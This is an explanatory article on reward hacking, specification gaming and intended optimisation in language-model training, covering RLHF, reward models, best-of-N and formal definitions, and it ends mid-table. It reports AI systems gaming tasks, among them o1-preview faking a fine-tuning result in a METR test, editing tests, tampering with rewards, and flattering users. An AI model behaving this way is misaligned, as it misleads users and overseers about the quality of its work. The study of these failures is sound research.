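# Reward hacking and intended optimisation: how training for reward can produce low-quality output

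## How human ratings become model behaviour

Reward hacking happens when a machine learning system earns a high score in training through behaviour that its developers would not have wanted to reward. In large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, researchers have applied the term to flattery, padded answers, invented evidence and computer code that passes its tests without doing its job. Some of these faults may instead come from intended optimisation, in which training increases exactly what its designers chose to increase and produces the fault as well. The distinction matters because a developer who blames a faulty score for something that users in fact like will try to repair the wrong part.

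Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. "About ten minutes" would do. Instead, the chatbot praises the question and the user's care about technique, spends a paragraph on the nutritional value of eggs, and lists five factors that affect cooking time, giving the ten minutes under the fourth. It then adds a summary and offers recipes. Probably no employee of the company wrote a rule asking for any of this. The explanation lies in how people's judgements of earlier answers were turned into a numerical score, and how that score shaped the model's habits.

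### From text predictor to assistant

A language model's first training, on text such as web pages and books, adjusts its parameters until it predicts the next word or word fragment well. At that stage, the model may continue a question about eggs with more questions about eggs instead of an answer. Post-training turns it into an assistant, first with examples and then with reward. The best-known form of the reward stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

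*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of the method that became the standard reference. The OpenAI team started with GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 in the training data). GPT-3 then learned to imitate these answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The model picks up the writers' manner as well as their facts, so courteous and thorough writers will already make it more courteous and thorough.

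The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. Ranking answers is much quicker than writing them, but it doesn't record the contractors' reasons. A contractor who ranked the longer of two answers higher may have valued a fact in it, its tone, or merely the appearance of effort, and the data would be the same in each case.

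### Turning comparisons into a score

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer, and far more numbers than contractors could supply. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts how well people would like the answer. The link between scores and choices is a statistical formula that the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* dates to Bradley and Terry in 1952:

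P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the probability to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the choices that people actually made. The loss for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)). This is about 0.13 if the reward model put the winner two points ahead and about 2.13 if it put the winner two points behind, so the second case leads to a larger correction. Because the predictions depend only on differences between scores, adding five points to every score would not change them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore chose to set zero at the average score of the contractors' own demonstrations.

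The formula places every answer to a prompt on a single scale, which human preferences don't fit well. According to the RLHF Book lecture, preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, are sometimes circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), and have several dimensions, which the score reduces to one. The score also reduces disagreement between raters to a difference in points. If 60% of raters prefer an answer with an opening compliment and 40% prefer the same answer without it, the best-fitting scores put the compliment ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. The reward model has recorded the split correctly as a small lead, but any later procedure that only looks for the highest score will choose the compliment every time, even for users who prefer the answer without it.

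In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of the contractors whose rankings they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of contractors left out of the training. The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so the reward models predicted a contractor's choices about as well as another contractor would. A higher score is possible. If every comparison split the contractors in the same proportion, 72.6% agreement would imply majorities of roughly 84%, and a model that always predicted the majority choice would score 84%. Overall accuracy also counts harmless and harmful errors alike. Random errors largely cancel out in training, whereas a slight bias towards longer answers pushes in the same direction on every prompt.

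### Optimising against the score

With a reward model in hand, the developers no longer need a person in the loop. Ouyang and colleagues used a further 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. The language model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) made high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, over and over. What the training raised was the following quantity, averaged over prompts x and answers y:

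r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model, fresh from supervised fine-tuning, gave it. The subtracted term is the drift penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 2.3, and the answer must earn 2.3β extra points of reward to pay for itself. Averaged over the answers that the new model gives, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

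The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, most comparisons involved answers by the supervised models, so scores for a model that had moved far from its starting point would rest on little evidence. The coefficient β sets much of the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training favours high-reward answers over the model's earlier behaviour. A small β lets the reward dominate, and a large one keeps the model close to its starting point. But the penalty depends only on how far the model has moved, so it treats a move towards accuracy the same as an equally large move towards padding, and padding may require a smaller move.

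In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT's answers were also more truthful. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that some faults remained, including "long hedging answers to simple questions", a milder form of the problem in the egg answer.

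Best-of-N selection is a simpler way to apply a reward, and it does not change the model's parameters. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Developers can use it to choose the answers users see or to pick examples for further supervised training. It selects strongly for reward, since with 16 answers, the chance that at least one falls in the top tenth of the model's answers by reward is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%.

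Researchers can treat the answers chosen by best-of-N as the output of a new model and measure how far it has drifted from the original. The usual formula for this drift is log(N) − (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of answers drawn. It gives about 0.6 for N = 4, 1.8 for N = 16 and 3.2 for N = 64, so drift grows slowly, with the logarithm of N. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) showed that the formula is not exact in general. If a model has only two equally likely answers, drift can never exceed log 2, about 0.7, but the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate enough for long answers with few exact repeats and few tied scores, and it lets researchers compare best-of-N with reinforcement learning by how far each drifts from the original model.

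### Tests, answer keys and rubrics

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three current sources of reward: human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics. A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution or by running code against tests. This removes the reward model and its errors. Developers still have to decide what to reward and by how much, since they may also care about style, consistency or length, which an answer key doesn't measure.

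Rubrics extend the method to open-ended tasks. The developers, or a model they use, break quality down into explicit criteria, another language model judges the output against each criterion, and a program combines the verdicts into one number. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, the method then depends strongly on the quality of the judge. In a related method, an AI judge replaces human raters in comparing outputs, so the reward inherits that judge's blind spots and linguistic preferences.

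"Training reward" is the general term for whatever number training actually raises, whether that is a reward model's score, a test result or a user's click on a thumbs-up button. Tests and metrics have their own characteristic fault, specification error, which is a gap between what they measure and what their designers wanted them to measure. For example, if a test file checks only two inputs, a function that returns the right output for those two and no others still passes every test.

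### Training reward, rater approval and quality

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) study rewards based on human judgement and distinguish three quantities that are easily confused in everyday talk of "what people want". R-train is the reward used in training. R-human is rater approval, meaning what people say they prefer or judge correct with the time and knowledge they have, often a few minutes and no specialist training. R* is what the developers actually want, such as the correctness of a program or an answer. Experts working without a time limit typically establish R*, which is too expensive to collect at scale, so developers use the other two. R* corresponds to quality, which has little meaning without a specified standard, such as correctness or the judgement of those experts.

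Reward-model error is the gap between the training reward and rater approval, and the approval gap is the gap between rater approval and quality. The developers could look for both gaps in the egg answer by showing raters the padded version next to a one-line version. If the raters pick the one-liner but the reward model scores the padded version higher, there is reward-model error. If the raters pick the padded version, and quality is judged by how quickly a cook finds the right time, the reward model may have predicted their choice perfectly and the problem is the approval gap.

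Wen and colleagues give reasons to expect an approval gap. People under time pressure rely on shortcuts and overlook subtle errors, and earlier studies they cite found people approving flawed answers that were assertive, sycophantic or verbose. (Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising the user when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else.) A reward model fitted to such approvals learns the raters' slight preference for confident prose and exaggerates it, so the two gaps can widen together. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, RLHF raised approval while barely raising correctness.

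Other researchers use a single gap. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a "proxy gap" as the true objective minus the training reward, without treating the raters' judgements separately. This is enough to show that training has gone wrong, but it is less helpful for deciding what to fix. More comparisons might correct a reward model that predicts ratings poorly, but they would only confirm one that accurately predicts the ratings of hurried people.

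### What low-quality output covers

People call bad machine prose "slop", but there is little agreement on what the word means. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 people with backgrounds in writing, journalism, linguistics, philosophy and language technology to define it. They sorted the answers into seven categories under three themes, and had three professional copy-editors mark passages of slop in news articles and in short answers to search queries.

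| Theme | Category | What it covers | Agreement (AC1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Little substance for the length | 0.55 |
| Information utility | Relevance | Matter that does not bear on the task | 0.24 |
| Information quality | Factuality | Errors, inventions, fallacies | 0.75 |
| Information quality | Bias | Slanted language, or a missing point of view where the text needs one | 0.73 |
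| Style quality | Structure | Repetition and formulaic sentence patterns | 0.15 |
| Style quality | Coherence | Poor organisation or sentence construction | 0.51 |
| Style quality | Tone | Unnatural, wordy, needlessly complex or ill-fitting language | 0.24 |

The last column shows how much the editors agreed on whether a text had each fault, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed fairly well about facts and slant, but much less about relevance, tone and structure, which account for most of the egg answer's faults.

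The editors hardly agreed on whether a given text was slop. The three pairs of editors scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Shaib and colleagues caution that kappa understates agreement when one label is rare, and the editors called only about 36% of articles slop. But AC1, another chance-corrected measure that copes better with rare labels, still reached only 0.07 to 0.21. The editors often marked the same stretches of text, with between 64% and 80% of highlighted passages overlapping, depending on the pair. They could therefore notice the same flaws and still disagree about whether the text as a whole was slop. Three editors are a small sample, and another three might have given different results.

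The faults that best predicted the "slop" label also varied with the text's purpose. In news articles, they were problems with density, relevance, coherence, tone and bias. In the search answers, which averaged 55 words in the pilot round, they were factual errors and poor structure. What counts as low quality therefore depends partly on the reader and the occasion, so anyone claiming that training has lowered quality needs to say whose standard they are using. Developers also cannot rely on a model judge without checking it. Given the same guide as the editors, GPT-5 labelled 8% of texts slop, while the editors labelled about a third, and its agreement with them was no better than chance.

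The seven categories describe prose, so they do not cover code written to game its tests. Sycophancy fits only loosely under tone, because a flattering answer can be dense, relevant and well organised. Training for reward may produce both kinds of low-quality output.

### Hacking, faithful optimisation or design

One explanation of the padded, flattering egg answer is reward hacking, in which the model exploits a flaw in the score. Wang and colleagues explain verbosity and sycophancy in general this way. They argue that a reward reduces many human values to one number, that this number still reflects surface features such as length and deference, and that training amplifies these features because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

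The score may also have no such flaw. Raters may like compliments and visible effort, the reward model may have learned that preference accurately, and training may have produced output that satisfies it. Training would then have faithfully optimised for approval, the target the developers chose. Whether the output is any good would depend on the approval gap, and training with a more accurate reward model would reproduce the padding more exactly.

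The remaining candidate is design, meaning that the developer wanted the trait. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, OpenAI deliberately changed GPT-5 to use phrases like "good question" and "great start" more often after users found it cold. OpenAI said its internal tests showed no increase in flattery, a known problem of the earlier GPT-4o. When GPT-5 opens an answer with "good question", OpenAI may therefore have intended it to.

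Design and approval are hard to separate in practice. When OpenAI announced *GPT‑5.1* (2025), it described its most-used model as "now warmer" and explained that users wanted AI that was "enjoyable to talk to" as well as smart. The company chose the warmth because people had asked for it. The InstructGPT contractors also followed priorities that the developer had chosen. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, but asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A single answer can also contain both a deliberate compliment and unintended padding.

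## What counts as reward hacking

Whether the padding in the egg answer is reward hacking depends on what the term means, and researchers use it differently. Most uses share the informal idea that a system satisfies its objective as written without achieving its purpose. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described solutions that are "valid in some literal sense" without meeting the designer's intent. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) used its title phrase for the same thing and collected about 60 examples. In one, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. In another, a boat in a racing game earned reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle and hit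 the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

Krakovna and colleagues blame such results on the specification rather than the learning algorithm. A researcher who only wanted to know whether the algorithm could find high-scoring behaviour would count the flipped block as a success. Surprise is not a reliable sign of hacking. The Go program AlphaGo astonished human experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, but the move helped win the game, as the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place AlphaGo's move and the flipped block on a single spectrum, and concede that they have no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of solution.

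### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, replaced "letter" and "purpose" with two reward functions: a proxy, which training raises, and a true reward, which expresses what someone actually wants. They compared the two over a set of policies. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, it consists of the probabilities with which the model gives each possible answer. If J₁(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns under the proxy, and J₂(π) is what it earns under the true reward, then the proxy is hackable when the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

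J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

One example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is one point per room cleaned. To keep the instructions short, the owner might reward cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, or only the attic.

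| What the robot cleans | True reward | Proxy: attic and bedroom count | Proxy: only the attic counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen always, attic half the time | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because if the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic, its proxy score rises from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1. Under the proxy that counts two rooms, the same switch leaves the score at 1, so training doesn't favor it. As long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, no other switch raises the two-room proxy's score while lowering the true reward, because the room this proxy omits is never worth more than a room it includes.

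Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe, depending on the numbers. Suppose the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, and the owner rewards the robot equally for each. This proxy is unhackable. It becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3 points, because cleaning the kitchen alone is then better than cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, but the proxy gives one point for the kitchen and a total of two for the other rooms.

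Even the safe-looking two-room proxy fails if the robot is allowed to act at random. The last row of the table describes a robot that always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic half the time. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, its proxy score rises from 0.5 to 1, but its true reward falls from 1.5 to 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this failure is general. If a set of policies allows small changes of probability in every direction, an unhackable proxy must rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If the proxy and true rewards are not constant and rank the policies differently, some small shift from one action to another raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average true reward. A robot can make every such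 shift if it randomises, but not if it must clean whole rooms. The result also holds for only the policies with high scores, or only those that behave almost predictably.

For a finite list of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, provided a technical condition holds. The original theorem omitted this condition, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added it. The same paper re-derived the negative result from a more general theory. The negative result is more relevant to language models because they sample their answers and training adjusts the probabilities in small steps.

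A reward can be hackable without having been hacked, because the definition requires only that a harmful switch between policies exist, even if training would never make it. A reward for washing dishes would count as hackable if some policy solved climate change and left the dishes dirty, although no training run is likely to start from that policy. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict for this reason, and they noted in 2022 that, with some care, developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

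Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed a less restrictive definition in *Correlated Proxies*. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour. This rules out the true reward with its sign reversed, because although training on it would do harm, nobody would have mistaken it for a measure of success. Hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy earned.

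In one simulation, a few self-driving cars shared the roads with human drivers and earned reward for the average speed of all vehicles. The true reward was the negative of total commuting time. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. After training, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 to about −57,380.

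This threshold works better for identifying disasters than padding. If training makes a chatbot much more accurate and somewhat wordier, so that its overall quality rises, no hacking has occurred under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, even if a flaw in the reward caused the wordiness. Skalse and colleagues' definition can isolate the fault if one compares the chatbot with an otherwise identical one that leaves out the padding. If the padding raises the training reward and lowers quality, the training reward and the true reward rank the two chatbots in opposite orders, as the definition describes.

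### Whose intention supplies the true reward

Both definitions take a true reward as given, so whether something counts as reward hacking can depend on which true reward someone chooses. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the designer's actual preferences, and Wang and colleagues use what developers actually want. Skalse and colleagues allow the true reward to describe either a narrow task or broad human values. They point out that a reward for a narrow task is a proxy for those broader values and will therefore be hackable with respect to them.

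If the training reward and the raters both favour the padded answer about eggs, it is a hack when judged by what a cook in a hurry needs, but not when judged by rater approval. For the developer, whether it is a hack depends on what the company was trying to produce.

The public's interests may differ from the developer's, so behaviour can be harmful without being reward hacking in the developer's sense. For example, a company might reward a chatbot for long conversations because it wants long conversations. If users then stay up half the night talking to the chatbot, this is not reward hacking by the company's standard, but the public might reasonably judge the reward to be badly wrong.

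The developer's intention is a sensible standard for diagnosing faults in training, since the developer chooses the reward and can change it. But that intention is hard to identify, because a company contains many people, who may never have discussed compliments. The online essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* avoids this problem by asking which behaviour the developers would have preferred the reward not to score highly. However, that question is easiest to answer after users have complained, when the company has a reason to describe an unpopular trait as an accident. Guidelines written before training are better evidence of what the company wanted.

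In experiments, the true reward is often itself a proxy. To test their definition on a language model, Laidlaw and colleagues used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger, more robust one as the true reward. Training on the small model's score without a drift penalty lowered the larger model's score from 16.37 to 9.16. They did not also train directly on the true reward for comparison, as they had in their other simulations, because they had found that enough optimisation pressure could produce hacking of the larger model too.

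### Exploiting a reward and gaming a task

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates two phenomena that share the name. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces behaviour that scores highly but that the developers would have preferred the reward not to favour. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task given in its prompt. Both involve a high score on a substitute for what someone wanted. In exploitation, the training reward stands in for the developer's intention, while in task gaming a measure that the model knows about, such as a set of tests, stands in for the user's. Both happen at once when a model learns during training to cheat on its tests because the test results determine its reward.

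Exploitation and task gaming can also occur separately. A reward model might slightly overvalue the word "genuinely", so that training produces a chatbot that overuses it. This is exploitation but not task gaming, because when a user asks for a cake recipe and the chatbot calls it "genuinely delicious", there is no test that the word could help it cheat on. According to the essay, training a model on documents about reward hacking can cause task gaming without any faulty reward to reinforce it. Task gaming can even develop when every outcome label in training is correct.

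Inferring the cause from the behaviour is therefore risky. The essay describes a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which models had to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what it did. After some failed attempts, OpenAI's o1-preview changed the script to copy a reference model and add random noise to the copy's parameters, which made it look as if the model had been fine-tuned. This is task gaming whatever caused it. To call it exploitation as well, one would need to know what reward o1-preview was trained on and how that reward had scored similar behaviour.

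Much current research uses "reward hacking" broadly. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) apply the term to any behaviour that satisfies an evaluation signal without fulfilling the intended task, whether or not it occurs in training. They combined material from eleven public datasets and sorted it into six categories, including sycophancy, evaluation gaming and reward tampering. They asked language models to identify the hacks in a sample of 5,021 responses, and the best models were right more than 93% of the time.

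Those detectors saw the prompt and the response, but nothing about how the model was trained. They could recognise a program that returned memorised answers instead of sorting documents into groups, but could not establish that a faulty training reward had produced the habit. A developer needs to know the cause, because fixing the training tests will help only if those tests taught the model to cheat. For other cases, *Confusion around the term reward hacking* suggests working on the model's dispositions, for example by making it more likely to admit failure. It also recommends using "reward hacking" only for exploiting a misspecified reward, which fits the older definitions, and "task gaming" for the rest.

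### Tampering with the reward

A system can also raise its reward by interfering with the process that computes it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, which excludes gaming an intact reward function. An agent can tamper with the function by rewriting its code or corrupting the feedback that trains it, or it can tamper with the information the function receives.

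In one example, an agent gains a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses a point for each rock. The agent would be tampering if it rewrote the reward function so that rocks earned points too. An agent that steered a boat in circles in a video game was not tampering, because the game's scoring worked as its designers had written it.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treated reward gaming and reward tampering as two forms of reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues also regard tampering as a special case of hacking, but they call the boundary somewhat imprecise because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering whenever its effects are visible in the environment. In sorting real examples, Quan and colleagues classify modifying tests as evaluation gaming, but count overwriting a grading function so that it always reports success as reward tampering.

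Whether an action is reward tampering or task gaming also depends on when it happens. A model that edits a test file during training has tampered with its reward if the test result determines that reward. If it makes the same edit in a customer's project after release, there may be no reward to tamper with, and the edit is task gaming.

Most flattery isn't tampering, since it appeals to tastes people already have. Flattery that changes those tastes comes closer. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a navigation system that nudges drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach, which makes the drivers easier to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to generate more "likes". A chatbot whose constant praise made people less tolerant of criticism would have a similar effect if it were later trained on their ratings.

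### Sycophancy on a wide and a narrow reading

Whether sycophancy counts as reward hacking depends on the choice of true reward. On a wide reading, it counts because the developers did not want it. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* classifies it as reward hacking when a reward model favours sycophancy more than the developers intended. Wang and colleagues and Quan and colleagues also include it in their surveys of reward hacking.

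On a narrow reading, sycophancy is reward hacking only if the reward model has misjudged what raters prefer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a clear case of reward hacking in this sense, in which text scores very highly with a learned reward function but badly with human raters. If raters prefer sycophantic answers, as research summarised in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests they often do, the reward model has recorded their preference correctly and training has exploited no error in it.

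The main argument for the narrow reading is practical. "Hacking" implies a flaw in the reward model, and fixing a flaw would not help if raters really do like flattery. The narrow reading also stops the term from covering every result that a developer comes to regret. If a company asks people which answers they like and trains on their choices, it has little reason to call the result a hack when the model produces answers they like.

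One argument for the wide reading is that developers usually consult raters as a means to an end. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained on human judgements of its attempts to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Because the evaluators did approve, the narrow reading would exclude this case, although both Krakovna and colleagues and Skalse and colleagues use it as an example of the problem.

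The robot hand's evaluators were mistaken about a fact, and would presumably have withdrawn their approval if they had seen the scene from the side. Some sycophancy is similar, in that a rater who rewards agreement with a false premise might well choose differently after learning it was false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which traces the problem to bias in human comparisons, concentrates on this kind. But the paper notes that other researchers also count excessive praise and approval-seeking as sycophancy, even when they involve no factual error. These are harder to call hacks, unless the developer had asked for candour, because a rater can see that a compliment is generous and still enjoy it.

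Another difficulty with the narrow reading is that raters compare single answers, while the formal definition compares whole policies. A rater may slightly prefer an answer with a compliment but be irritated by a chatbot that compliments every question. Accurately predicting which single answer raters prefer therefore does not prove that they would prefer a chatbot trained on that preference.

Much of the disagreement disappears if we also identify the gap that caused the flattery. If raters liked the flattery but the developer did not want it, it is reward hacking in the wide sense, caused by an approval gap. If the raters did not like it either, it is hacking on both readings, caused by reward-model error. If the developer wanted approval for its own sake and accepted whatever produced it, the flattery results from intended optimisation.

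### Whether gaming requires intent

Formal definitions of reward hacking do not require the model to intend to deceive anyone, though words such as "gaming" and "cheating" suggest it. The definition by Skalse and colleagues refers only to policies and the rewards they earn, without assuming anything about how training arrives at a policy or what the system is aiming at. One of their introductory examples is universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to appear more selective, where the admissions officers presumably knew what they were doing. Another is an evolved electronic circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of producing its own oscillation, without having any concept of a goal.

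The same is true of best-of-N selection with language models. If a reward model overvalues length, a program that keeps the highest-scoring of 16 answers will tend to keep padded ones, even if the model that wrote them has no information about the reward. Everitt and colleagues likewise define "instrumental goal" in purely causal terms. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward.

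Some narrower claims do depend on intent. Calling a model reward-seeking means that it chooses an action because it expects a grader to reward it. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* observes that the distinction between exploitation and task gaming becomes less clear for such a model, because earning reward has become the task on which it cheats. Quan and colleagues' deception category also depends on intent, since it requires strategic concealment.

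There is some evidence that models can recognise their own cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites METR's finding that models which cheated on its tasks showed awareness that users did not intend this behaviour. Such awareness affects how developers should try to correct the behaviour, but reward hacking does not require it. A model that pads its answers only because padding earned reward in training can meet the definition without any awareness of a grader.

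## How optimisation produces traits that nobody chose

Training for reward makes high-scoring answers more frequent. If an unwanted trait such as padding is more common among a model's high-scoring answers than among its answers in general, training also makes that trait more frequent, even if nobody intended it. A trait that training produces without anyone specifying it is called an emergent trait.

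The first premise only describes what reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection do. The second is a factual claim about a particular model and a particular reward, and it may be false. If padded answers score worse than concise ones, the same training removes padding. The argument also assumes that the model already pads some of its answers, because selection can only favour answers that the model produces.

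The mathematics cannot establish that nobody chose the trait. Padding would spread in the same way if an employee had deliberately rewarded it, so evidence about whether anyone chose it has to come from what the developers wrote, said and did.

### From a lead in reward to a more frequent trait

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* turns the argument into a theorem. It starts from the usual training objective, reward minus a drift penalty, and assumes that training finds the best possible model. For such a model, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the result. The quantity r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must therefore be the same for every answer y to a given prompt, and rearranging gives

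π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(k·r(y)) / Z, where k = 1/β

π₀ is again the starting model, and k is the optimisation pressure, which is large when the drift penalty is weak. Z is the average of e^(k·r) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

Each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against other answers by e^k. The opening compliment that 60% of raters preferred raised the reward by about 0.4 points. Suppose that 10% of the starting model's answers open with such a compliment and that the answers are otherwise equally good. Although the raters are still split 60 to 40, the share after training is 14% at k = 1, 46% at k = 5 and 86% at k = 10.

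The general result covers any measurable trait g, whether it is present or absent, like a compliment, or a quantity, like length. The average of g after training is the starting model's average of g · e^(k·r), divided by Z. Subtracting the original average of g leaves

change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(k·r)) / Z

Z is always positive, so the trait grows exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that g and e^(k·r) tend to be high in the same answers of the starting model. The formula contains no term for anyone's goals, and it applies equally to flattery and to the number of commas.

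For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes

change in the trait's share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of the starting model's answers that have the trait, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(k·r) among answers with and without it. Under weak pressure, e^(k·r) is close to 1 + k·r, and the test is simply whether answers with the trait score higher on average. Under strong pressure, the few highest scores dominate the averages, which can reverse the direction.

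Suppose that half of a model's answers are padded and the other half are concise. Every padded answer scores 1. Of the concise answers, 10% are brilliant and score 3, and the rest score 0. Padded answers have the higher average score, so under light optimisation pressure (k = 0.5) their share rises from 50% to 55%. Under stronger pressure (k = 2), brilliant answers make up most of the output and the padded share falls to 15%. In other cases, the padded share can fall under light pressure and rise under stronger pressure. A trait may therefore change in one direction in a trial run under light pressure and in the other direction in the full run.

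The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when a trait is very rare. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* concludes that a model that is confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, should hardly become more sycophantic, which is true under moderate pressure. But m₁ grows exponentially with k, so a rare trait can still take over if the answers that carry it score highest. The formula rules this out only if the trait never occurs at all (p = 0).

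Best-of-N selection has its own version of the result. An answer wins if all the other N − 1 draws score no higher. If U(y) is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y, this happens with probability U(y)^(N−1), and

change in the average of g = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

With 16 draws, an answer at the 90th percentile of reward becomes about 3.3 times as frequent, and a median answer becomes about 2,000 times less frequent. Only the ranking matters, so a lead of a hundredth of a point has the same effect as a lead of ten points. This formula is exact except when there are ties, whereas reinforcement learning only approximates the exponential one.

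The researchers also tested the second premise, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and publicly available reward models scored them. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had a higher average score than the corrections. They then applied best-of-N to a model's ordinary answers. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others, as the theorem predicts.

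On most prompts, selection made the model more accurate. The size of the remaining minority is uncertain because the instructions to agree and to correct may have produced different styles. The researchers acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding partly to an encouraging tone. This uncertainty matters less for the best-of-N result, since the measured gap predicted the direction of change regardless of what caused the gap.

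### When more selection makes answers worse

An unwanted trait can spread while the answers as a whole improve, and the harm may appear only later. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt. Quality is the probability that an answer is acceptable for its purpose. The reward is 60% quality and 40% a misleading score for a feature unrelated to quality.

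| Answer | Starting probability | Quality | Misleading score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

For the egg question, A might be a short correct answer, B a vague one, and C a rare, beautifully formatted answer that usually gives the wrong time. The reward looks reliable at first because it correctly ranks A above B, and C is so rare that reward and quality have a correlation of about 0.88 across the starting model's answers.

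Gans uses the example for reinforcement learning, but the same numbers apply to best-of-N. C wins if the model draws it at least once in N samples, which has probability 1 − 0.98^N.

| Answers drawn | Chance that C wins | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
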